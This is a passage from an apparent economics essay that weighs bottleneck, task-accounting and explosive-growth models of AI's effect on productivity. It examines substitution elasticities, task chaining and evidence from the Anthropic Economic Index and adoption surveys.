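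Coey also expects firms to aim research at bottlenecks, where the returns are highest, whereas new ideas in the model improve machines at the same rate on every task. Because the model has only one stock of ideas, it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. These objections are reasons to distrust the slow forecast, but Coey does not quantify them or offer a fast forecast, and admits that suggesting extensions to the model is vastly easier than building them.

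### The data this view predicts

If bottlenecks dominate, researchers should find large speedups on individual tasks and little change in national growth. Task accounting predicts the same thing as long as AI covers only a small part of the economy. The two views' predictions differ as AI keeps improving on tasks it already does. Under task accounting with fixed spending shares, each further halving of a task's cost adds the same amount to productivity, whereas in a bottleneck model each halving adds less than the one before because the task takes up a shrinking share of spending.

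Computing has followed the second pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If AI does the same, its share of income should eventually fall while its use keeps growing. A rise in the next few years would not count strongly against the theory, since computers' share also rose at first.

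On this view, automating most of a job's tasks can raise the value of the people who do the rest. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. This is because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects wages to fall where AI can do every task, as it may for Uber drivers.

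National productivity figures are weak evidence for the prediction, though they also seem to fit it. The Fortune article *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research on two measures of productivity. It reports that output per unit of labour has risen solidly in recent years, while total factor productivity has grown little since a surge after the pandemic. The researchers take this to mean that individual employees are working faster. But heavy investment in data centres could produce the same pattern under any of the theories, because extra capital raises output per worker without raising total factor productivity.

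The automation rate would be more informative. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, the share of tasks left to people halves every 41 years. At the computer industry's 4.2 percent, it halves in under 17. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of all work at 1.4 percent by mid-2026, or about 0.4 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT. Their modest scenario for 2030 would raise the pace to about 0.8 percent a year, and their extreme scenario to about 10 percent. The comparison is rough because usage data count some assistance as AI's work and leave out automation by other machines. Still, AI use to date is well within the range of ordinary automation, and the extreme scenario would take it to more than twice the computer industry's pace within four years.

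## The view that AI can make growth accelerate

Bottleneck models predict modest growth as long as people have to do some of the work. The case for explosive growth is that this dependence on people could end. Machines could replace workers in production, AI could replace researchers in producing ideas, or both could happen. Trammell and Korinek survey models of each channel.

The argument starts from today's economy, in which machines and workers are complements. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, so adding machines alone eventually stops raising output per person. Growth then depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. That technology has improved by about 2 percent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

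An earlier edition of Trammell and Korinek's survey distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit. In a Type II explosion, it rises so fast that output would become infinite by a definite date. Neither can physically continue forever, so the practical claim is that growth could follow such a path for some time before land, energy or something else ran short.

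### When machines can replace workers

In the simplest model, a machine can do anything a worker can:

Y = mK + bL

where

- Y is output in a year;
- K is the value of all machines;
- L is the number of workers;
- b is what one worker produces in a year;
- m is what a machine produces in a year, as a fraction of its own cost.

Because machines can build more machines, the economy no longer needs extra workers to grow. Once machines produce nearly everything, the growth rate is m times the share of output that people invest, minus the rate at which machines wear out.

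The speed of this growth depends on how much machines produce each year relative to their cost. Epoch AI's *GATE* model cites a global saving rate of about 27 percent and uses a depreciation rate of 6.5 percent a year. At those rates, a machine that produces half its cost each year gives growth of 7 percent, and one that produces its full cost gives about 20 percent. Growth of 30 percent requires machines that produce their full cost in about nine months. If they take four years, growth is close to zero. Accumulation alone can therefore sustain growth once machines replace workers, but growth is explosive only if the machines are productive enough. If research also keeps making machines more productive, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

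This can happen before machines can do every task. Suppose that machines can do 90 percent of tasks, that one machine does the work of one person, and that the economy needs equal amounts of every task. Firms will move all their workers to the remaining 10 percent only if there are at least nine machines per worker. With 99 percent of tasks automated, they need 99 machines per worker. If automation rises from 90 to 99 percent before the number of machines per worker rises from nine to 99, some people will keep doing tasks that machines can also do. An extra machine then adds as much output as an extra worker, so a shortage of workers no longer holds back growth.

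This condition comes from a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Trammell and Korinek summarise. If automation permanently outpaces capital accumulation, growth follows the simple machine equation above. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and capital keeps up, growth stays steady. This view and the bottleneck view therefore differ largely on the speed of automation. In Korinek and Suh's calibrated scenarios, machines take over every task within a finite time, and wages rise and then fall to a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, but think the later fall depends on details of the transition that existing data cannot settle.

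Full automation may also arrive without a sudden advance in AI. If someone can build a machine that does all human work, even at a very high price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. We can't tell from this argument when that would happen, so it supports explosive growth at some point much better than explosive growth soon.

Natural resources would slow the process, though perhaps not by much at first. If land and other resources keep a 5 percent share of income, machines can take at most 95 percent. At that limit, Zeira's formula divides technical progress by the 5 percent resource share instead of labour's share, so the same technical progress of 1.33 percent a year would give growth of about 27 percent instead of 2 percent. If other inputs were poor substitutes for resources, the resource share would rise and growth would eventually slow.

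### When AI does the research

The second channel concerns the growth of technology, which economists often write as

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

where A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. The exponent λ describes how much more progress comes from doing more research at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

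Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, A^(φ−1) · R^λ. When φ is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances unless the amount of research keeps rising. If the number of human researchers grows at n percent a year, the growth rate settles at λn/(1−φ). Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/(1−φ) is about one third for the whole economy. If the research workforce grew by 3 percent a year, technology would then grow by 1 percent a year. With a constant workforce, its growth would eventually fall toward zero.

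AI changes this because better technology can supply more research. Suppose that R rises in proportion to A^θ, so that a 1 percent improvement in technology brings θ percent more research. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^(φ−1+λθ)

Growth accelerates if λθ is greater than 1−φ, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λθ is smaller. In the simplest case, θ is 1, because the number of research computers grows in proportion to technology.

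The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, technology starts out growing at 10 percent a year after AI has taken over research, and λ is 0.5. The first case uses Bloom's estimate for the economy, and the second uses the ratio for semiconductors, where efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce.

| | Whole economy | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|
| λ/(1−φ) | 1/3 | 5 |
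| 1−φ | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| φ−1+λθ, with θ = 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Time for technology to double | 10 years | 6.1 years |
| Time to double again | 20 years | 4.6 years |
| Time for a third doubling | 40 years | 3.5 years |
| Eventual result | Growth fades towards zero | Infinite after 25 years |

A different λ would change the speed but not the direction, as long as the ratio in the first row stayed the same. The first case could still begin with a large burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of researchers in the world now. This computing capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months.

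The ratio may be higher for AI than for people. The average ability of researchers may have declined as research has expanded, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI system. Correcting for this decline raises the economy-wide estimate from one third to about three fifths. A large AI system might also coordinate better than a large group of people. For software, Trammell and Korinek infer a ratio above 1, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly.

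They also give reasons the feedback might fail. Some experiments have to happen one after another, so more researchers may not help beyond a certain point. Progress may depend on information that only real economic activity generates, in which case millions of virtual scientists would run short of data. Competition could weaken the incentive to innovate, because a firm earns less from a discovery that a rival's will soon replace. Measured speedups on research tasks do not by themselves show whether any of these limits will take effect.

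### How the two channels reinforce each other

Automating production lowers the threshold that research must meet for growth to accelerate. When output per worker rises, the economy can accumulate more capital, and some of that capital can do research. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a constant capital share α, θ equals 1/(1−α). If α is one third, θ is 1.5, and growth accelerates when λ/(1−φ) is above two thirds. Under the estimate of one third for λ/(1−φ), growth would accelerate only if the capital share were above two thirds. Under the estimate of three fifths, the capital share would have to be above only 40 percent, which is slightly below the 42 percent that Jones and Tonetti report for American private business in 2023.

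That comparison is rough, because it applies ratios estimated in one setting to another. It also assumes that capital's share stays constant as capital accumulates, which makes acceleration easier than it is under the bottleneck view. If capital and labour remain complements in production, θ returns to 1 and neither economy-wide estimate passes the threshold.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several kinds of research. In its model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5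 percent automated.

A simplified calculation shows why automating even a little research outside software can matter so much. Suppose that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever either software or hardware becomes twice as efficient. Growth then explodes if the ratios λ/(1−φ) for the two sectors, each multiplied by the share of that sector's research done by AI, add up to more than 1. If software had a ratio of 0.8, fully automating software research alone would produce a burst of growth that faded. But if AI also did 5 percent of hardware research, where the ratio is about 5, hardware would add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.05.

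This calculation assumes that human and AI research are fairly good substitutes. If they are complements, the human part increasingly holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, but people who emphasize bottlenecks doubt that it will. The simulation also starts from full automation of software research, so its six-year figure can't be used to predict when an explosion would begin.

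### A model of the whole process

*GATE* models the steps from AI investment to output. Investment buys effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Some of this compute goes to training, and larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" on those tasks, and their output pays for more investment.

In the model's default setting, automating every task requires a training run of about 10^36.5 effective operations, roughly 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025. This figure comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The model allows values from 10^33 to 10^41, so it provides little evidence about when every task could be automated.

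GATE uses the conservative assumption that general productivity stays constant, so AI does not speed up science as a whole, and research improves only chips and AI software. The model's rapid growth therefore comes mainly through the first channel, in which society accumulates digital workers as it accumulates other capital. Its treatment of investment is very optimistic, because a single planner who knows how automation will unfold directs all of it to benefit a representative household.

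Potlogea and Ho simulated how much three obstacles would slow growth. They had investors take into account only part of the returns on research, gave investors even odds that automation would stall at 30 percent of tasks, and prevented workers from moving out of automated tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive near full automation. However, all the simulations assume that AI can eventually do every task.

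The model conflicts most clearly with observation on investment. In the default simulation, it was best to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 125 times the $200 billion that GATE uses for actual initial spending on computing. Adding the research and uncertainty obstacles reduces initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main cause of the gap, but take it as some evidence that the world is investing too little. It is also evidence that the model leaves out costs or risks that investors can see. In a review published by Epoch AI, Ben Golub points out that, unlike the model's planner, the people who control research spending do not take its full benefits or harms to others into account. Epoch AI lists calibrating the model against real-world data as work still to do.

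### The physical work that remains

The main objection to all these models is that much essential work is physical. An AI system that can design a hospital still needs suitable machines to lay the pipes or lift a patient. This could be very restrictive. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, unlimited cognitive work raises output by just under a fifth. The same problem applies to research that needs laboratories, prototypes or clinical trials.

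People who expect explosive growth reply that AI will remove these obstacles too. In one version of the argument, quoted in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), robotics may take longer and regulation may slow adoption, but automated researchers would quickly solve whatever problems still prevented full automation. Trammell and Korinek argue more cautiously that even if automating research gave only a temporary boost, that boost could lead sooner to machines that automate production, and growth could then continue through the first channel.

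A second reply is that growth can accelerate even if machines replace people only in making more machines. Robots that could build robots, mines and power stations might multiply rapidly while people still cooked meals and cared for children. But if those services remained essential and few machines could help with them, people's consumption would grow slowly even as the stock of machines grew rapidly.

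These replies give good reasons to think that physical bottlenecks could be temporary, but they are much less persuasive about how long the bottlenecks would last. Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI needs roughly 10,000 times as much data as the human brain to learn the same thing. If AI's data requirements keep halving each year, closing that gap would take about 13 years, and physical data are often expensive to collect. *GATE* also cites evidence that a new chip factory takes about two years to begin production. More AI researchers might shorten these delays, but the models mostly assume how quickly that would happen.

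### Early and late signs

If growth is going to accelerate, some signs should appear well before others:

| Sign | Expected timing | Difficulty in interpreting it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computing runs far ahead of AI revenue | First | Investors may be mistaken |
| AI speeds up software research, and then hardware research | Early | A burst that later fades would look similar |
| Firms make machines and robots with less and less labour | Before a production-led acceleration | Consumer industries may look unchanged |
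| Output growth rises well above 3 percent a year | Late | The surge may be temporary |
| Labour's share of income falls towards zero | Late | It may hold up if AI automates only research |
| Wages fall | Last, if at all | They may rise first |

The early part of this sequence follows from how the models work. In *GATE*, investors move resources into chips and data centres before AI produces much output, because they expect future automation. Research can also improve AI systems for some time before those systems change production elsewhere.

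Evidence for the later signs is still weak. Trammell and Korinek report that the economist William Nordhaus's tests, updated to 2025, show no general acceleration, and that there is little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers of machines starting to reproduce themselves without labour. They add that ordinary economic statistics could give almost no warning of an explosion that starts in research. Steady growth figures are therefore compatible with an imminent acceleration, but they are not evidence for one, because task accounting and bottleneck models also predict steady growth.

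## How easily AI-performed tasks substitute for the rest

Bottleneck models and models of accelerating growth differ most in their predictions for the period when AI does many tasks and people still do the rest. How far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work in that period depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index shows how much the value of σ matters.

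For that edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and one million records from businesses that run Claude inside their own software. Claude estimated how long the work would take a person with and without AI. Anthropic weighted the time savings by the tasks' shares of working time and wages, and converted the total into extra US labour productivity growth over the next ten years, in percentage points a year:

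| Assumption | Claude.ai | Business records |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, counting failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| σ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1, counting failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

To count failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's time saving by Claude's success rate on it.

Anthropic assumed the values of σ in the table rather than estimating them. Its records show which tasks got faster, but not whether a school with better lesson plans could manage with fewer hours of teaching. The table therefore shows only how much the gain depends on σ. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the gain by 2.4 for Claude.ai and by 3.7 for business use. Business use is more sensitive because it is concentrated in fewer tasks, which worsens bottlenecks when σ is low and increases the gains from specialising when σ is high.

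The calculation applies σ only between tasks within an occupation. Across occupations, Anthropic adds up the gains with Hulten's theorem, as though σ were 1. The calculation therefore allows a shortage of classroom hours to limit a teacher's output, but doesn't allow for a shortage of teachers limiting the economy's output. If occupations are also complements, the figures for σ = 0.5 are too high.

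Another simplification makes the same figures too low: the formula keeps each worker's day divided between tasks as it was before AI. Suppose a teacher spends half the day preparing lessons and AI triples the speed of that half. At σ = 1, the teacher's output rises by 73 percent. At σ = 0.5, Anthropic's formula gives 50 percent, but a teacher who could move some of the saved time into the classroom would gain 61 percent. About half of the 23-point loss from complementarity therefore comes from keeping the teacher's division of time fixed.

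The treatment of rare tasks matters about as much as σ. Anthropic gives no speedup to any task with fewer than 200 observations, a cutoff it chose to reproduce an earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Counting every task with at least 15 observations raises the estimate at σ = 1 to roughly 5 points a year. The cutoff also affects the results when tasks are complements (σ below 1), because the formula treats a task with no data as one that AI does not speed up, which makes it a bottleneck by assumption.

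### Estimating σ from prices and spending

Researchers could estimate σ by watching what happens to spending on a task when it gets cheaper. In the task model, as Korinek and colleagues write it,

task's share of spending = starting share × (task's relative price)^(1−σ)

where the relative price compares the task's cost with the average for all tasks. The exponent is 1−σ because buyers increase the volume by σ percent for each 1 percent fall in price, while paying 1 percent less for each unit. After a tenfold fall in a task's relative price, the model predicts:

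| σ | Volume of the task | Spending on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | 0.20 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The test misleads when AI spreads to new tasks at the same time. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the price falls tenfold, so that spending on each existing task drops to 0.32 of its old level. If the number of tasks AI performs also grows tenfold, and the new tasks are similar in size, total spending on AI rises 3.2-fold, the same increase that σ = 1.5 would produce with no new tasks. An analyst who looked only at total spending would mistake strong bottlenecks for weak ones.

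A fixed basket of tasks, like the basket of goods behind a consumer price index, would separate the two effects. Statisticians would choose tasks that firms gave to AI at the start, such as transcribing calls or translating product descriptions, and ignore any that AI took on later. They would also have to count what firms pay people for the same tasks. Otherwise a firm that moved the rest of its translation from staff to AI would seem to be spending more on translation, when it had only changed who did the work.

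With such a basket, the test could distinguish the values of σ that modellers use, provided the cost of a finished task fell far enough. After a tenfold fall, spending drops to 20 percent of its old level if σ is 0.3 and to 40 percent if it is 0.6. But the cost of a finished task includes the time people spend preparing and checking it. If AI charges are only a tenth of that cost, a tenfold fall in AI prices makes the finished task just 9 percent cheaper. Spending would then fall by about 6 percent if σ is 0.3 and 4 percent if it is 0.6, and no ordinary survey could detect the difference.

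The basket should therefore consist of tasks that AI does with little human involvement. There are probably enough of these tasks, since *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified 77 percent of business transcripts from August 2025 as automation, although firms may still check some of that output.

### What buyers have done as prices fell

No published study has followed a fixed basket of this kind, but several have measured its components. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, which it extrapolates to about $280 billion for all private firms. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. It finds that the price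 of AI of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year because of the arrival of better models rather than sellers cutting prices on old ones. The marketplace's revenue grows about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year.

Applying the 70 percent price fall to both sets of spending figures shows how badly the totals can mislead:

| Spending data | Change in one year | Implied σ if AI does no new tasks | Growth in tasks needed if σ = 0.5 |
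|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the Atlanta Fed's figures | 1.5-fold | 1.35 | 2.8-fold |
| OpenRouter customers | 12-fold | 3.1 | 22-fold |

An elasticity of 3 would mean that tasks were excellent substitutes, which hardly anyone in this debate believes. It is more plausible that OpenRouter gained customers who brought new kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues note that its paid revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI developers. The Atlanta Fed's figures are less extreme, but the calculation assumes that everything firms buy as AI gets cheaper as fast as the models do. Both sets of totals are compatible with an elasticity above or below 1.

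*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that overall demand responds little to price. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies meter AI use.) It also finds that some very cheap models led people to use them for far more tasks and consume more tokens in total. It treats this as some evidence of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. But if the extra tokens went to new tasks, they are little evidence of how easily AI-performed tasks substitute for the rest (σ).

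Even the price is hard to define. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that a model as capable as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. But the average price that buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant, because they kept moving to better models. The test would show almost no fall in price if it used that average. Newer models can also use many tokens reasoning before they answer, so the price of a token and the price of a finished task can move differently.

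Other evidence comes from the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. For a task that takes up a small share of spending, this elasticity is approximately σ. Demirer and colleagues compared the daily prices of companies that host the same model and found an elasticity just above 1. Customers can easily switch between those hosts, so demand for one host should respond to price much more than demand for AI as a whole. The result therefore suggests that the elasticity for the whole market is below 1, which would favour the bottleneck view.

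The estimate describes only the short run, though, before software companies have had time to redesign their products around cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues also could not fully rule out that prices were responding to demand. If a host raised its price because demand was high, customers would look less sensitive to price than they are.

Appel and colleagues compared tasks instead of hosts. Across broad occupational categories, businesses used Claude more for work that cost more, with a 1 percent higher cost associated with about 3 percent more use. This mostly reflects the popularity of programming, which is both costly to run and valuable. Among tasks with similar characteristics, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with 0.29 percent less use. That figure would match the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume if it were read directly as σ.

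The match is much weaker evidence than it looks. Appel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and their estimate measures the response to AI charges, whereas σ depends on the response to the full cost of the finished task. If AI charges made up all of that cost, the estimate would imply a σ of 0.29. If they made up a tenth, a 1 percent cut in charges would lower the full cost by only 0.1 percent, and the same response would imply a σ of about 2.9. The estimate could therefore fit an economy with severe bottlenecks or one with almost none.

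Some evidence suggests that AI charges are a small part of the cost of the work. Demirer and colleagues report that models with openly published weights cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter traffic in December 2025. Buyers may have stayed with closed models because benchmarks miss real differences in quality, but they would also have little reason to switch if they spent most of their money on staff and very little on tokens.

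### The estimates that modellers borrow

Modellers have no direct estimate of σ for AI, so they take it from studies of other technologies and periods. Korinek and colleagues use a value of 0.5, based on a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum. That estimate is for substitution between three broad groups of occupations, but they apply it at a much finer level, between individual performances of tasks. In their model, a contract review done with AI and one done without it are imperfect substitutes, with the same σ of 0.5 as a contract review and a plumbing repair.

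Elasticities of substitution usually depend on how finely researchers divide up the work. Customers may find two contract reviews almost interchangeable, even if more legal advice cannot easily make up for less plumbing across an economy. An estimate for three broad groups could therefore be too low for individual tasks. The same estimate could be too high for the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses the elasticity (σ) between tasks within a single job, where the order and mix of work may be nearly fixed.

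Studies of occupations disagree on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Burstein, Morales and Vogel, also from 2019, that finds values above 1. Such values could reflect changes in what people buy as well as in how goods are produced. If translation gets cheap, for instance, publishers can bring out more foreign novels and commission fewer domestic ones. That change would not appear in a study of how one publisher divides up the work on a given book.

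Jones and Tonetti also reach a low σ, but they start from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. A typical survey finds a median of about 0.5. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) estimates around 0.4 to 0.5.

These estimates should be upper limits for σ. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms shift towards the tasks that machines already do, to an extent that depends on σ. They also give machines some of the tasks that people used to do. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, so σ alone must be smaller. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti concluded that σ should be 0.5 or lower and used 0.5 as their main value. They later changed it to 0.3.

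The reasoning is sound within their model, but the limit is loose. It allows both 0.1 and 0.5, which give very different results in their model. The limit also applies to the way people and machines divided tasks in the past. AI may divide them differently, leaving people with tasks that are easier or harder to do without than before.

Their better evidence is that computers' share of business income has fallen since 2000, as computing got cheaper. This applies the price and spending test without a fixed basket, but that strengthens the result here, because firms kept finding new uses for computers, which should have raised spending on them, and the share still fell. So σ was probably below 1 for computing as a whole. Whether it is also below 1 for AI depends on how closely AI resembles earlier computing, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

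### Tasks that depend on their neighbours

The task equation also assumes that firms can decide task by task whether to use AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model jobs in which firms cannot do this. In their model, work is a sequence of essential steps, so σ between steps is zero. AI can run several adjacent steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final output.

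For example, a data scientist might have to fetch some data, analyse it and draft a report. Suppose that:

- checking AI's output takes 20 minutes, however many steps it covers;
- AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time;
- after a failure, AI repeats the work and the scientist checks it again;
- the scientist can do the analysis by hand in 15 minutes.

Considered on its own, the analysis should be done by the scientist, because checking AI's version would take longer, at 22 minutes on average. But doing it by hand splits AI's work in two, so the scientist has to check the data, do the analysis and check the report, which takes 59 minutes in all. If AI does all three steps as a chain, the scientist checks only the report, and the expected time is 27 minutes. AI therefore takes over the analysis, even though the scientist is faster at that step.

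If AI got each step right only 60 percent of the time, doing the analysis by hand would take 82 minutes, compared with 93 for the AI chain. The chain becomes faster once the success rate passes about 64 percent. Small improvements in AI can therefore have little effect for a long time, until one leads a firm to reorganise the whole sequence.

Data on AI use fit this account. The researchers combined Claude records with expert ratings of which tasks AI can speed up, and ordered the tasks using a catalogue of business processes documented by practitioners. No such catalogue exists for ordinary occupations, so they used a language model to order those tasks. In both sets of data, AI did consecutive steps far more often than would be expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. Where the steps suited to AI were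 scattered, firms used it for fewer of them, even when the number of suitable steps was the same.

These patterns are correlations, and neighbouring steps may share features that the ratings miss, such as having all their information in one database. Claude records show that people used AI for two adjacent steps, but not that AI ran them together without a check in between. The most persuasive finding compares similar steps in different workflows, because this removes many of the differences between the steps themselves.

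Chaining makes σ harder to measure. Spending on AI for one step can jump because AI has improved at the step next to it, and with a basket of single steps, that jump would look like easy substitution. A basket of whole workflows, such as producing a monthly sales report, would avoid this error, but σ still might not stay constant. Measured price responses could be low while AI is too unreliable for long chains, then rise sharply once firms can hand over whole sequences of work.

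## Whether AI use is spreading to harder tasks and slower sectors

The value of σ determines how much output rises when AI takes on a given set of tasks. The theories also disagree about how large that set will become. Use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling, and most of the disagreement is about the ceiling.

- Task accounting, in Acemoglu's version, implies a low ceiling. Use climbs through the easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, and flattens when only hard ones remain.
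- In models of accelerating growth, the ceiling rises as AI improves. Whenever use starts to flatten, better models open up harder tasks and the curve turns upward again.
- Friction-based forecasts imply a different curve for each sector. AI Frontiers gives the example of the OECD, whose economists expect AI to add little more than half a point to annual productivity growth. Use keeps climbing in software but stalls in places like hospitals, where licensing boards, insurers and liability law limit what firms can do with AI.

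Bottleneck models are compatible with all three curves, because they concern what happens to output once AI has spread.

Two of these accounts predict that AI use will level off, but they differ on where. If hard tasks are the obstacle, use should stop spreading at the same kinds of work in every sector. If regulation is the obstacle, a bank should use AI to summarise documents much more than a hospital does, even though the task is about equally easy in both.

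### Claude records since early 2025

The Anthropic Economic Index provides a series of task-level figures, which Anthropic updated in January 2026 and again in March:

| | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks (cumulative) | 36% | – | 49% | about 49% |
| Ten most common tasks, share of Claude.ai chats | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
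| Ten most common tasks, share of business records | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Claude.ai chats classed as augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% | slightly higher |

The first row cannot fall, because a task that appears in one sample counts from then on. Part of the increase from 36 to 49 percent would have happened even if nobody had changed how they used Claude, since each new sample includes rare tasks that earlier ones missed. The flat figure for February is therefore more informative than the earlier rise. Anthropic found that almost every task in the February sample had appeared before. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that AI use is spreading, so a flat result from the company is more credible than a rising one.

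This looks like the plateau that task accounting predicts, but three months is a short time, and the task list is coarse. Correcting errors in software is a single entry, whether the job is a one-line fix or the overhaul of a whole program. People could start using AI for much harder work without adding a task to the list.

Coverage also depends on whose customers the researchers study. Anthropic first estimated that AI was used in at least three quarters of the tasks in about 4 percent of jobs. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, repeated the calculation with public ChatGPT conversations and got 0.4 percent. Their sample was smaller and included conversations with much older models, which probably explains some of the gap.

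Even an accurate count of the tasks AI is used for can be a poor measure of how much working time it affects. Anthropic found Claude use in only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data, takes up most of their time, and Claude does it well. Claude use covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

The top ten tasks' share of chats fell because programming was shifting from Claude.ai to the business channel and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of chats, with more questions about sport, shopping and home maintenance. Users were not moving into harder work, and the average wage attached to a task fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

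Established users show the opposite pattern, with the schooling needed to understand their prompts rising by almost a year for each year since they signed up. People who joined at least six months earlier also have a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after controls for the task, the model and the country. Newcomers with simple questions could therefore lower the average while experienced users take on harder tasks. But people who found Claude unhelpful will often have left, so those who stayed may always have been better at using it.

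The trend in automation versus augmentation is also unclear. Appel and colleagues reported in 2025 that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time, but three months later augmentation was ahead again. One possible reason is that people now delegate work through other products. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated from 1 to 5 how much decision-making users left to Claude. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in chat and Cowork, its other agent product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. A falling automation share on Claude.ai therefore doesn't show that people are delegating less overall.

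### Success on longer tasks

Success rates by task length are more direct evidence about difficulty. In the business records from November 2025, Claude succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of tasks that would take five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In Claude.ai chats, success falls more slowly with length, and the line would reach 50 percent at about 19 hours, perhaps because people correct Claude as they go. Time savings are also larger for tasks that require more schooling. Claude's own estimates imply a ninefold speedup for prompts at high-school level and a twelvefold speedup at college level, and the difference remains after adjusting for lower success on the harder tasks.

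A gradual decline in success as tasks get longer fits Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuum better than it fits a sharp boundary between easy and hard tasks. But the true decline may be steeper than the measured one, because users choose which tasks to give Claude. An accountant who has seen Claude mishandle a complicated tax return may stop asking for help with such returns. The data would then omit tasks Claude was likely to fail, and the measured success rate on long tasks would be too high.

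Selection can also hide progress, because people may give a better model harder versions of the same task. The success rate could then stay level even as models improve a great deal. Anthropic points out both problems.

Task length also leaves out much of what Acemoglu means by a hard task. A five-hour programming job may come with a test that shows whether the code works, but nobody can judge a five-minute hiring decision until much later. Claude judged its own success, so its judgments may have been least reliable on the tasks that are hard to score. The length data are therefore modest evidence against a sharp limit on the length of tasks AI can do, and very weak evidence about tasks without a clear measure of success.

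### Adoption by firms and workers

Surveys cover every provider's customers, but their estimates of AI use differ so much by method that only changes within one survey are worth comparing. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when larger employers count for more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) uses data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026.

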